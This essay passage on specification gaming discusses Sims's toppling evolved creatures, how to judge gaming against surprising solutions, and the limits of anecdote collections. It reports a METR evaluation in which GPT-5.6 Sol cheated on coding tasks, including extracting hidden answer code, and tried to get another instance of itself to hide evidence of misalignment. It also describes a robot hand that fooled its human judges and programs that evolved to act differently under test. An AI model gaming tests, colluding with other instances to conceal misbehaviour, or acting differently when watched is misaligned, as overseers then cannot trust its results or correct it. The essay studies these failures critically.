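Hayles's argument works best for the contest. A creature that falls onto the cube gains control of it, as the rules required, so Sims's objection was largely a matter of taste. In the walking test, he already had a goal, and excluding falls brought the score closer to it. Hayles also mentions creatures that propelled themselves by hitting their own bodies with paddles, which worked because of an error in the simulated physics. Wanting accurate physics would be reason enough for Sims to correct that error.

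She argues persuasively that people who say evolution discovered walking leave out the person who first ruled out falling. Lehman and colleagues complain similarly that scientific papers usually present the final successful experiments as if there had been no others.

### Failed score or valid solution?

Toppling can be defended as a valid solution. Sims's program selected for average ground velocity in a world where bodies could fall, and the towers had a high average ground velocity. The test did not require legs. Sims also hoped that evolution would get past the limits of human design, so it is awkward to reject a design because no human wanted it. Lehman and colleagues note that "you get what you select for" is the first rule of directed evolution, in which biologists breed proteins for practical uses.

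Krakovna and colleagues accept this view for one purpose, which is developing learning algorithms. A researcher doing that wants to know how well the algorithm achieves the objective it is given, whether or not the solution uses a loophole. From this perspective, they write, specification gaming is "a good sign."

Relying on gravity can't disqualify a creature either, because walkers rely on it too. *Animated Artificial Life*, on Jeffrey Ventrella's website, repeats the performance artist Laurie Anderson's description of walking as almost falling, catching the fall with one foot, then almost falling again. Gravity carries a walker forward for part of every step, as it carries a falling tower. But the walker can continue because its muscles or motors help raise its body again with each step, while the tower uses up its height in one fall.

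The argument that toppling is a failure rests on the score's purpose, which was to help Sims find creatures that could travel over land. A fallen tower travels no farther in a longer test, so its high score was a poor guide to how it would do in a slightly different test of the same ability. Krakovna and colleagues call such behavior "problematic" for anyone who wants the intended outcome, and they blame the specification.

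Both sides can agree on everything the creature did and still disagree about whether the task is the formula or the aim behind it. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate gaming from desirable surprises, and they place both on a spectrum. The flipped Lego block is near the gaming end. Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal against the champion Lee Sedol, is near the other end.

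Some entries on Krakovna's list could be classified either way. One describes the simulated skeleton from the Learning to Run challenge, which increased its reward by hopping and diving. If the skeleton can keep hopping, it is much like the robot that walked on its elbows, but diving is closer to what the falling towers did.

Sims's case is easier to judge because his aim is clear. He wanted to evolve locomotion and changed the test when he got falling towers, so the score did not measure what he wanted. Someone who used the same test only to compare two search algorithms would have no reason to reject a falling tower.

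### How much the anecdotes can prove

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. A case could get in only if someone noticed the behavior, thought it worth submitting and persuaded the organizers to include it. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing similar happened, so the collection can't show how often falling creatures win.

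Ordinary papers probably have the opposite bias, since researchers tend to leave out attempts that went wrong. Cases that nobody noticed are missing from both. Krčah's poles would have been among them if he had not watched them.

Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This judgment draws on long experience, but it concerns the share of surprises that involve such a gap, not the share of experiments. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, and acknowledge that the results would still depend on self-reports.

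The two biped studies come closest to giving failure rates, but the bipeds' bodies could not grow, and neither study counted dives separately. There is even less evidence about failure rates for evolving bodies, because the accounts of Sims's, Krčah's and Ha's creatures don't include the number of runs.

Krakovna's list does not fill this gap. Contributors submit examples through an online form, so the list's growth partly reflects its popularity. It also overlaps heavily with the 2018 collection. *Specification Gaming Examples* credits Lehman and colleagues for five of its seven entries on evolved creatures, so adding the two collections together would count those cases twice.

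The evidence supports the more limited claim that a sensible-looking score can rank a falling tower above a walker. Because of the mechanics, this would happen again under the same conditions. It would be unfair to conclude that the experimenters were careless. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known.

### Cheating in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol

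A recent evaluation of an AI model shows how much a result can depend on which successes are counted. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

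METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
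|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The model's behavior is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

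The same problem of what to count arises with the evolved creatures. A toppling rod can beat a crawler if the fall counts, but scores nothing if it doesn't. Discarding attempts loses information in both settings. METR lost all its data for several informative long tasks this way. Sims used a settling period to test creatures after they fell. If he had discarded them instead, he would not have learned which ones could crawl once they were down.

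The argument that the behavior was a valid solution is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol wherever a task prohibited the strategy it used, since Sims's towers broke no stated rule. Sims's score also produced the towers through selection, while METR was measuring a model that OpenAI had already trained. METR's result therefore does not show that its scoring taught the model to cheat, though METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often cheating occurs.

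Evolution also involved no reasoning about the scorer. Mutations were random, and the only feedback was how many offspring each creature had. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, showed what METR calls "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that can do this may look for a weakness within a single attempt and may also try to hide what it has done. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that the misbehavior was fairly overt, but would worry that later models had learned to avoid detection if they misbehaved much less.

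Krčah could catch his somersaulting poles by watching them, because his observations didn't affect their scores. Watching is less reliable when the viewer's opinion is part of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgments of whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it.

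Evolution can produce behavior that evades a test even without a model of the scorer. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Charles Ofria, who evolved small computer programs that copied themselves. He wanted to stop them from getting faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

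Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterward. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Sims's towers existed only in the test, so selection could not favor behaving differently outside it.
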